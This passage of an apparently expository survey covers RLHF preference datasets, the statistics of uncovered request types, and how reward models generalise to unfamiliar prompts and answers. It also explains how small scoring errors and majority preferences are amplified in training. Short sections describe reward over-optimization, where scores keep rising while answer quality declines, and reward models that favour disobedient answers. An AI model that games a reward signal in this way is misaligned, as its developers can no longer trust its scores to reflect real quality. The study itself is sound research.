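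People may make rarer kinds of request as they gain experience. OpenAI sorted tasks into 53 categories and found that users had tried twice as many of them six months after signing up as in their first 28 days. The count is cumulative, so it could not fall, but the increase means that a user's early requests are an incomplete guide to the later ones.

### What the public preference datasets contain

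Companies choose the requests in their own preference data, and Lambert points out that this choice sets the topics a model trains on. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Even a small labelling contract costs around $500,000. It might deliver judgements weekly for six weeks, and developers often discard much of the earliest data. The public datasets are therefore only a partial guide to what the leading companies use.

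HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, contains conversations in which hired workers talked to a model and chose between two replies. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human judges. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the latest in a series of NVIDIA datasets, Wang, Zeng and colleagues recruited specialists in science, programming and languages. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) based the judgements in *WildFeedback* on real users' complaints. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

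| Dataset | Comparisons | Who judged | Not in English | Where the requests came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | Hired workers | 0% | The workers' own chats |
| UltraFeedback | About 61,000 | GPT-4 | 0% | Existing collections of instructions and user prompts |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | Hired workers and specialists | About 20% | WildChat and ShareGPT |
| WildFeedback | 20,281 | Users, as interpreted by GPT-4 | Not reported | WildChat |
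| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 annotators | 66% | Set prompts and the annotators' own |

The early data differ from real use in length as well as language. User messages average about 19 tokens in HH-RLHF, 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 296 in WildChat, although a few very long messages raise the WildChat average. Wang and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF prompts as simple and not very varied, and attribute this to the limited abilities of the models available at the time.

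Code makes up 22% of HelpSteer3-Preference, and science and mathematics another 12%, whereas programming accounts for about 4% of ChatGPT messages. Wang and colleagues weren't aiming to match the frequencies of real use. They used stratified sampling, which divides the available prompts into groups and draws a chosen number from each. For the general and scientific requests, they defined the groups by topic and prompt complexity. This gives uncommon kinds of request more weight than a random draw would, as long as the grouping separates them from common ones.

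Within the code and multilingual portions, however, each language's share follows its share in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted by April 2023. Python makes up 38% of the code examples, and Bash, a language for giving commands to an operating system, makes up 1% (about 90 examples). Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual examples, and Indonesian makes up 2% (about 170).

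OpenAI lists Arabic among the three most common languages on ChatGPT after English, but two of the most multilingual public preference datasets lack it. HelpSteer3-Preference covers 13 languages besides English, and Community Alignment adds Hindi, but neither includes Arabic. Commercial datasets may well include it.

Cleaning the data also removes some unusual requests. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair of answers, and dropped the pair if any judge marked both answers as invalid or if the judges disagreed strongly. These rules make the remaining labels more reliable, but they are also more likely to remove requests that neither model could answer well, which are presumably more likely to be rare.

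To build WildFeedback, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 search 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction or annoyance, such as a user thanking the model or telling it to revise something. About 13% contained such a sign. A reply that annoyed the user usually became the losing answer, and a model wrote a winning one from a summary of what the user seemed to want. The prompts include the earlier conversation and average 929 tokens, compared with 186 in HH-RLHF and 159 in UltraFeedback.

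This method can pick up odd requests that no dataset designer would think of. It misses users who leave without complaining and those who don't notice an error, who may be numerous when the subject is obscure. GPT-4 agreed only moderately with human annotators about which messages expressed dissatisfaction (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

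Even when pooled, the preference datasets have too few examples of some values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, searched six datasets for pairs that illustrated each of 66 values and found enough pairs to train on for only 49 of the values.

### How much a random sample misses

Probability theory gives a way to estimate how quickly new data should close such gaps. Suppose that requests fall into distinct kinds and that any one request is of kind $i$ with probability $p_i$. A developer draws $n$ requests at random. Each draw misses kind $i$ with probability $1-p_i$, so all of them miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The chance that the next user's request is of a kind absent from the sample is therefore

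$$M_n = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^n$$

Statisticians call the share of requests expected to belong to kinds missing from a sample the expected missing mass. Each missing kind counts in proportion to how often users ask for it. A kind that makes up one request in 1,000 is almost certain to appear in a sample of 10,000. A kind that makes up one in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from that sample and a 37% chance of being absent from one ten times as large.

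The total depends on how many rare kinds there are. Many collections of words, names and search queries roughly follow a power law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. If requests do the same, the $i$-th most common kind has probability $p_i = C\,i^{-a}$, where $a$ is greater than 1 and $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a smaller $a$, rare kinds make up a larger share of requests.

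When $p_i$ is small, $(1-p_i)^n$ is close to $e^{-np_i}$. Kinds much more common than $1/n$ therefore nearly always appear in the sample, and kinds much rarer than $1/n$ mostly do not. The boundary lies at the rank $r$ where $C\,r^{-a} = 1/n$, which gives $r = (Cn)^{1/a}$. Adding up everything beyond that rank gives approximately

$$\int_r^\infty C\,x^{-a}\,dx = \frac{C}{a-1}\,r^{-(a-1)} \;\propto\; n^{-(a-1)/a} = n^{-(1-1/a)}$$

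Replacing the sharp boundary with the exact exponential changes the constant in front but leaves the power of $n$ the same. For an endless list of kinds, the results are:

| Exponent $a$ | Missing with 10,000 requests | Missing with 100,000 | Reduction from ten times more data | Data needed to halve the missing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 68% | 4 times as much |
| 1.2 | 24% | 16% | 32% | 64 times as much |
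| 1.1 | 48% | 39% | 19% | 2,048 times as much |

Random collection soon covers nearly everything if the distribution of requests has a light tail, but if the tail is heavy, a developer can spend ten times as much on collection and still leave a large share of use uncovered.

Nobody has published a good estimate of $a$ for chatbot requests in general. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* gives 1.2 for questions about code and documentation, citing earlier work, and describes chat as having almost no repetition. It also reports that the top 10% of code and documentation queries account for 45% of the traffic. But with an exponent of 1.2 and 1,000 kinds of query, the top 10% would account for more than 80%, so 1.2 is at best a rough guide.

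A company with access to its own logs could estimate the missing mass without the exponent. In a sample of $n+1$ requests, the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is $(n+1)M_n$, so the share of requests that are the only one of their kind estimates the missing mass. This is known as the Good-Turing estimate. If 2,000 requests in a sample of 10,000 were the only one of their kind, about 20% of future requests would be of kinds not yet seen. Outsiders can't do this with the published results from Clio, because its privacy rules remove the single-request groups that the estimate needs.

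### What the calculation leaves out

A model can handle kinds of requests that it never saw in preference training. InstructGPT is a near example, since it had partial success with French and code, which were both scarce in its training data. Missing mass is the share of requests that require the model to generalise, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails on them. If 20% of requests are of unseen kinds, a 5% failure rate on those requests adds one percentage point to the overall failure rate, and a 50% failure rate adds ten.

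The formula also counts a kind of request as covered after one appearance. One comparison among 40,000 may have hardly any effect on the model, and the judge may have picked the worse answer. Requiring perhaps ten or a hundred examples of each kind would make the uncovered share larger.

The result also depends on how finely the requests are divided. A small sample covers medical advice if that counts as one kind of request, but it doesn't cover every combination of illness, age and language. The useful level of detail is the one at which learning to answer one request well helps the model answer others of the same kind. That level depends on the model as much as on the requests.

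Zhao and colleagues measured coverage without drawing such lines. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B on the opening prompts of different datasets and checked how well each copy predicted the prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted the prompts in ShareGPT and in Open Assistant, a volunteer-built dataset, better than any copy except the ones trained on those datasets. Under this test, a dataset gets partial credit for requests that resemble its own. But the test only measures how well a model predicts prompts, and a model can predict a question well and still answer it badly.

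Finally, the formula assumes that the training requests come from the same distribution as later use. Let $q_i$ be the share of kind $i$ in the source that a developer draws from, which may differ from its share in use. The expected missing mass becomes

$$\sum_i p_i\,(1-q_i)^n$$

and any kind with $q_i = 0$ contributes its full share $p_i$ however large $n$ grows. No amount of further sampling from ShareGPT as it stood in April 2023 will produce questions about later events. Scripts and copied prompts also reduce the effective size of a sample. On the other hand, a developer who knows of a gap can raise $q_i$ on purpose. A few hundred requests in Arabic would do more for Arabic speakers than a million more from an English-language source.

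### More prompts or more answers

Developers can expand a preference dataset by adding prompts, collecting more answers to each prompt, or having more people judge the same answers, but only new prompts reduce the missing mass.

A developer who wants 36,000 pairs could use 36,000 prompts with two answers each, or 1,000 prompts with nine answers each, since ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. With an exponent of 1.2, the first dataset would miss about 19% of use and the second about 35%. The second may still take less work to label, because annotators read 1,000 prompts instead of 36,000. But the 36 pairs from each prompt are drawn from the same nine answers and all concern the same request.

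More answers can still help if they differ in the right way, as an experiment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows. The researchers varied only the candidate answers to a fixed set of prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. For each of four broad values, such as traditional or secular-rational ones, a judge based on GPT-4o picked the answer that fitted the value better. The researchers then tried to teach the value to two Llama models with four methods, including a few-shot prompt and DPO.

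In one version of the data, a single model generated each answer independently. In another, the answers came independently from 21 different models. Models trained on either version beat the originals only about as often as chance. In the third version, a single model was asked to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. Training on those answers raised the win rate to roughly 70% to 90%.

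The 21 models' answers mostly leaned the same way, so the judge rarely had a real choice. A preference for something that no candidate offers cannot appear in the data. A dataset may therefore include an unusual request and still teach the model little about it, because both answers made the same mistake. The missing-mass formula doesn't capture this problem. The experiment is only indirect evidence about factual or technical requests, because it concerned values and the same judge both labelled the data and scored the results.

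Having more people judge each prompt makes the labels more informative but does not widen the range of requests. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, so it can show where people disagree. HelpSteer3-Preference uses several judgements per pair to help remove mistakes.

### What happens as preference data grow

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the accuracy of their reward models rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of percentage points, so each extra comparison improved accuracy less than the one before. They tested the models on further comparisons of the same sort, so the trend describes accuracy on familiar requests.

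On tests of agreement with human preferences, a reward model trained only on *UltraFeedback* beat earlier open reward models by more than 6 percentage points on average. Adding other open datasets to the training data raised accuracy by another 3 to 4 points. This made the data both larger and more varied, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that larger and more diverse training data improved the reward model. During reinforcement learning, sampling more answers to each prompt helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off. Larger language models gained less from RLHF when the reward model stayed the same. Extra computing power improved results less in RLHF than in pretraining.

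The effect of scale also depends on what is being tested. *WorldPM* (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs from public internet forums. With more data and larger models, they became steadily better at spotting deliberately misleading answers. On questions with a definite answer, mainly the larger models improved. On tests of subjective preference, such as style, scale brought no consistent gain. Forum votes are plentiful and cover many obscure subjects, but they reflect the tastes of the people on those forums.

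Careful selection can make up for having much less data. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the roughly 40,000 examples in HelpSteer3-Preference, far fewer than in HH-RLHF, and scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which test whether a model picks the better answer. That was about 10 percentage points above the best earlier results they knew of. They also started from a strong 70-billion-parameter model, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

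Zheng and colleagues found something similar with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on 45,000 conversations with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, about 33 million tokens. It scored 6.03 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 6.17 for Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 370 million tokens from ShareGPT. A third version, trained on 39,000 conversations in which users had voted for a weaker open model's answer, scored 5.86. Users had chosen the better of the answers they were shown, but those answers were still worse than the stronger models' answers.

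The largest recent effort, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), began with 40 million preference pairs. People checked a portion of them with the help of search tools and language models, and their judgements then guided automatic labelling of the rest. Reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million selected pairs, took the top scores on seven benchmarks. Further tests indicated that both the curation and the amount of data contributed to the gains.

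The main results of all these studies are test-set averages, which rare kinds of request hardly affect. Curation could increase or reduce coverage of these requests. It helps when the curators look for what is missing, as Wang and colleagues did with programming and other languages, but a filter that keeps only clear, confidently labelled pairs may remove unusual requests while the benchmark score goes up.

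## How reward models judge unfamiliar prompts

A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers to a limited set of prompts, but it can score an answer to any prompt. RLHF relies on this ability, which lets developers run reinforcement learning on prompts that nobody has labelled, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. In principle, developers can therefore train on rare requests without paying people to compare answers to them. This works only if the scores stay accurate on prompts unlike those in the comparisons.

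### Prompt shift and response shift

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer as input, and either can be unfamiliar. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) separates the two cases. In prompt shift, the prompts differ from those in training, as when a reward model trained on cooking questions scores answers about tax law. In response shift, the prompts are of the same kind as in training, but the answers come from a different source, such as a newer model.

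Every RLHF run produces some response shift, even on familiar prompts, because each update changes how the model writes while the reward model stays the same. A rare request usually brings both prompt shift and response shift. For example, a question in Kazakh normally gets an answer in Kazakh, so both are in a language that is rare in the reward model's training data.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. They used a small reward model trained to compare English summaries, with the text to summarise as the prompt. They machine-translated the prompt, the two summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and checked how often the reward model still gave the better summary the higher score. Guessing would be right 50%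 of the time.

| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

A reward model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so the choices it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands.

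Unfamiliar summaries worsened both measures more than unfamiliar prompts did. LeVine and colleagues then inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. When they scrambled the summaries lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too. Scrambling the prompts had much less effect, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected.

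That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a score that depends mostly on the answer will stay stable when the prompt is strange but will be a poor measure of whether the answer fits the prompt. The experiment also covered only one reward model, one task and three languages that are common on the web.

The reward model's scores were only a weak sign of unfamiliar input. Given one original and one translated example, a measure based on the scores identified the translated one 73% of the time when the summaries were translated, but only 63% of the time when the prompt was. Guessing would give 50%.

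### Explicit rewards and the reward implied by DPO

A DPO-trained model's probabilities imply a reward that can also be used to rank answers. Lin and colleagues compared this implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same data. They trained each of three language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on one preference dataset and tested it on that dataset and five others.

The explicit reward model and the implicit reward performed about equally on familiar data, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On unfamiliar datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of them. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

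The datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so the researchers also ran two controlled tests. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, both judged by the same labellers. For response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had versions of Llama 3 write new answers. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

The difference also affected the models trained with these rewards. In iterative DPO, a model writes new answers, a reward ranks them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The starting model beat GPT-4 in 10.1% of comparisons. Two rounds with the explicit reward raised this to 13.9%, while two rounds with the implicit reward raised it to 11.1%. The prompts in these rounds were new to both rewards.

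### Success on distant subjects

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 pairs of datasets, with one dataset in each pair for training and a different one for testing. In some pairs, the two datasets were simply very different. For example, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned only to judge answers to Python programming problems, picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time.

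Reward models trained on ordinary instructions did not reliably recognise when an answer followed the instruction. The researchers tested them on pairs of answers in which the one that followed the instruction differed from a typical good answer. Some prompts asked for a wrong answer, and others gave an instruction but mentioned a $100 reward for doing the opposite. The reward models often scored the disobedient answer higher.

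Clymer and colleagues found a partial explanation in the pretraining prior. As a baseline, they picked whichever answer the base model assigned a higher probability as text. The trained reward model's choices matched this baseline on 70% of the test examples and the correct labels on 66%. The more probable answer is also the better one most of the time, which helps to explain the success on US history. But the right answer to an unusual request may be one that rarely appears in ordinary text, and favouring probable text then leads to mistakes.

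The base model could generally have done better, since fine-tuning on at most 650 examples of the target task brought accuracy close to 100% on most of the 69 shifts. Larger models generalised better across the big changes of subject, but on average did no better on the pairs designed to expose mistakes.

The researchers gathered 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark, which includes both plain changes, such as from English to Spanish answers, and deliberate traps. The best of seven training methods scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15. Because the researchers picked the shifts for difficulty, that proportion doesn't estimate how often a reward model fails on the unusual requests people send.

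### Newer and harder tests

Reward models and the tests for them have improved a great deal since then. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, which used pairs of answers.

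The new prompts probably account for only part of that drop. A reward model that gets 93% of pairs right would get all three comparisons for a prompt right only 80% of the time ($0.93^3$) if the comparisons were independent. The real users' prompts also came through the project that produced WildChat, so they are mostly new examples of familiar kinds of request.

The top reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones, but 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. This again suggests that reward models are better at judging general quality than at judging whether an answer meets an unusual demand.

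Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, directly tested whether reward models can match answers to prompts. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four sound answers in different styles, then four prompts that each called for a different one of those answers. In a task about defining armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suited a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suited a request for a talk to teenagers at a community workshop.

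Under this design, a reward model that ignores the prompt would rank the four answers in the same order every time, so it would get exactly half of the pairs right and put the right answer first for exactly one prompt in four. Among the 24 reward models tested, the highest scores were 70.0% for pairs and 49.3% for putting the right answer first. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B put the right answer first 46.6% of the time, far below its 84.1% on RewardBench 2.

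Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice. The reward model with the best accuracy on pairs ranked the four answers identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time, though this is a strict standard, since swapping the two worst answers counts as a change. They also confirmed that DPO's implicit reward is weak. Of two models built on the same base, the explicit reward model got 62.7% of pairs right and the DPO model got 55.4%. Language models wrote the benchmark's prompts and answers, so the figures may differ for real users.

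In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in reward models by collecting the cases on which the models disagreed most. They rewrote prompts from public tests to make them more complex, had a range of models answer them, and picked the ten sharpest disagreements between each pair of ten reward models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then decided which answer was better. An older reward model with 27 billion parameters came first, agreeing with Claude in 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, with 24.9%.

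These percentages are not error rates. When two reward models disagree about a pair, one of them must be wrong, so the average across all ten is about 50% however good they are. The result still shows that the ranking of reward models on a fixed benchmark can change completely on harder, less familiar material, at least when an AI system is the judge.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately reward models judge responses from a dataset they weren't trained on. They mainly studied training on labels from a weaker model, but for reference they also trained reward models on the original labels. The table gives the accuracy of reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Anthropic Helpful is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

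| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The reward model trained on HelpSteer3 was 79.3% accurate on HelpSteer3 but only 61.0% accurate on Anthropic Helpful. A reward model trained on Anthropic Helpful reached only 72.6% there, perhaps because those labels are noisier, so training on a different dataset accounts for about 12 points of the 18-point drop. The average loss from training on a different dataset, across all the datasets and models tested, was 5.2 points.

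Unfamiliar prompts are only one possible cause of the reward models' apparent errors. The datasets also differ in answer length, with preferred answers averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The judges followed different rules, and GPT-4 judged UltraFeedback, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements between judges. Le and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate these causes.

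### How a scoring error becomes behaviour

The damage from a wrong score depends on how strongly training responds to it. RLHF rewards high scores and charges a price, $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a single prompt $x$, the best possible balance has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

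Each answer's probability is its probability under the reference model times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. The number $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

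The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL term is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same, so no model scores higher than $\pi^*$.

When we compare two answers to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

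*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives two equally good answers equally often. If the reward model scores one of them 0.3 too high, training multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{0.3/0.1} = e^3$, or about 20, and the trained model gives it about 95% of the time.

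An error of 0.3 is small under the Bradley-Terry model, equivalent to predicting that 57% of people would choose an answer when the true figure is 50%. At the optimum, this error of 7 percentage points in predicted preference changes behaviour by 45 points.

The KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is the same for every prompt. A small $\beta$ does little harm where comparisons were plentiful and the reward model's scores are accurate. On an unfamiliar prompt the scores are probably less accurate, but the training objective gives them just as much weight.

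Some kinds of error are harmless. If the reward model gives every answer to a strange request the same score, the optimum for that request is the reference model, and training changes nothing. Errors do damage when they create large differences between scores that don't reflect real differences in quality. The reference model also gives some protection against bizarre answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that the reference model considers a million times less likely than its rival needs a score about 1.4 points higher to become equally likely at the optimum.

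The formula describes an ideal endpoint that real training usually stops before reaching. It also treats each prompt separately, as if the model could change its answers to one without affecting its answers to any other. The formula can't predict how the model will respond to a request that never comes up in reinforcement learning, because that depends on what the model carries over from other prompts.

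### What happens to minority preferences

The same arithmetic applies when the reward model is perfectly accurate but people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Dividing by 0.1 gives about 4.1. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the odds of A over B after training are about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

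Slocum and colleagues prove the general rule for two answers. If a share $p$ of people prefer an answer, its probability at the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so even slight majorities grow:

| People who prefer A | Answers that are A |
|---|---|
| 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 99.9999% |

DPO has the same optimum. Only at $\beta = 1$ would the model's answers match the split among people.

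A user with an unusual preference will therefore almost never get the answer they would have chosen unless they ask for it. Asking helps in principle, because a request for a blunt, two-line reply is a different prompt, and the reward model can score answers to it differently. But the *RMGAP* results suggest that reward models often fail to favour the answer that best fits such a request.

Whether this sharpening is a fault depends on why people disagree. If 60% of judges pick the correct answer to a factual question and 40% make a mistake, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is an improvement. On a matter of taste or values, the same sharpening removes a legitimate view. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise.

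It can also reduce the range of methods a model tries. In an example from the same paper, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. A model trained on these preferences might try a construction every time, even on a problem that needs coordinates.

One proposed remedy splits the KL penalty into two parts, one for staying close to the reference model and one for keeping answers varied, so that a developer can set them separately. At one setting, the model's answers are divided in the same proportions as people's preferences. In experiments, quality fell before the model reached that point, and a setting in between worked best.

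*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) defends RLHF on different grounds. It compares how useful an RLHF model is on average, across users with diverse preferences, with the best average any model could reach. The RLHF model nearly matches that best average when the training data come from the same distribution as the model's answers before RLHF. When the two distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

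This is compatible with the over-representation of majorities. Suppose everyone gains 1 from their preferred answer and nothing from the other. With the 60/40 split, always giving the majority's answer averages 0.60, and the 98/2 model comes very close. A model that matched the population would average only 0.52, but people in the minority would average 0.40 with that model and about 0.02 with the 98/2 model.

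Giving everyone the majority's preferred answer therefore produces the higher average benefit as long as everyone has about the same at stake. If the 40% gained 3 from their preferred answer, giving that answer to everyone would produce a higher average, 1.2 compared with 0.6 for the majority's answer. Comparisons record which answer people chose, so they reveal such differences only if people with more at stake also choose more consistently. The guarantee also weakens with response shift, which is probably greater for requests that are rare in the training data.

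### Keeping to familiar prompts

Developers can avoid some of these errors by not using the reward model to score responses to unfamiliar prompts. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe how NVIDIA trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their reward model had 72 billion parameters and was trained on 82,000 preference pairs. When they ran RLHF on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, misleading scores often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They therefore ran RLHF only on a subset of the prompts used to train the reward model.

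The researchers also left out mathematics and competitive programming prompts, because programs could check those answers more reliably in later stages. In an early run that included mathematics prompts, the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell by 2%. Larger reward models judged unfamiliar answers better, while smaller ones tended to respond to style more than to overall quality.

Two features of this recipe probably made it sensitive to bad scores. It had no KL penalty, so the closed-form optimum doesn't apply and nothing in the objective held the model near its starting point. The training method also compared eight answers to each prompt and rescaled their scores:

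$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt's scores the same spread. If the reward model gives eight answers to an unfamiliar prompt nearly equal scores that differ only by noise, the rescaling makes that noise as influential as a clear difference on a familiar prompt. Under the closed-form optimum, nearly equal scores would have little effect.

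A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem, however. Malik and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models and a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. Most reward models with decent benchmark scores gave similarly good results. But even with a high-scoring reward model, performance dropped significantly when the reward model had learned from one collection of prompts and reinforcement learning used another. It dropped even more when the reward model and the model being trained had different starting points.

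Restricting reinforcement learning to prompts from the comparison data keeps the reward model's scores accurate, but any kind of request missing from the comparisons is then missing from both stages of training. The model's behaviour on those requests then depends on how well it generalises from the rest of the data. To cover them directly, a developer can't just add prompts, but has to pay for new judgements or find another way to check the answers.

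Some of the generalisation here was good. After RLHF, the score of the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without lengthy reasoning rose from 59.2% to 70.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, although the RLHF prompts contained no code. But its score fell from 70.8% to 50.1% on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions such as word limits. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall partly to a conflict between those limits and the qualities that the reward model scored highly. A later training stage, in which programs checked whether the model followed instructions, more than reversed the fall, and the finished model scored 90.2%.

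### Better accuracy and worse answers

Even on familiar prompts, too much training against a reward model can make answers worse. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert describes how the reward usually keeps rising while the quality of the answers first improves and then declines. Anthropic's researchers saw this in 2022 after splitting their preference data in half and fitting a reward model to each part. They trained a language model against one reward model, and after about 150,000 training samples, further gains in its scores were no longer matched by gains in the other's.

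Developers who use DPO can't always rely on accuracy on held-out comparisons to decide when to stop training. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF. As the model moved further from the reference model, it kept getting better at picking the preferred answer in held-out pairs, but the rate at which its own answers beat the reference model's peaked and then fell.

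The cause is probably DPO's loss, which depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in each pair change relative to each other. Suppose the winner and the loser each start with a probability of 1%, and training lowers the winner to 0.5% and the loser to 0.05%. The winner is now ten times as likely as the loser, so both the loss and the accuracy improve. But nearly 1.5% of the probability has moved to other answers, which nobody has judged. This is another case of response shift, because the held-out pairs contain answers from the dataset, while users see answers from the model.

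In the same experiments, RLHF showed no such decline. Its reward score and win rate rose together over the whole range tested, though longer training might have changed this. DPO did better while the model was still close to the reference model, where direct human judgements were more useful than a reward model's estimates.

He et al. propose combining DPO and RLHF by adding a term to DPO that scores the model's own new answers. This beat both DPO and RLHF on their benchmarks. The scores come from DPO's implicit reward, which generalised worse than an explicit reward model in a 2024 comparison by Lin et al. Giving the added term a small weight limits the risk from poor generalisation.

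## How trained models handle new topics, languages and phrasings

Users see only the answers of the language model trained on a reward model's scores, and those answers must still be good when a request was in neither model's training data. To measure this, researchers train a language model on one kind of request and test it on another. The new requests may differ in topic or language, ask for more obscure facts, or just be worded differently.

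### From Reddit posts to news articles

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested each stage of RLHF on unfamiliar inputs, at a time when nearly all researchers tested models on the same kind of input they had trained them on. They compared three ways of producing answers, all based on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The first used a model with only supervised fine-tuning. The second trained the supervised model further, using reinforcement learning against a reward model with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. In the third, best-of-16 sampling, the supervised model wrote 16 answers and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. This third method shows what a reward model contributes without reinforcement learning.

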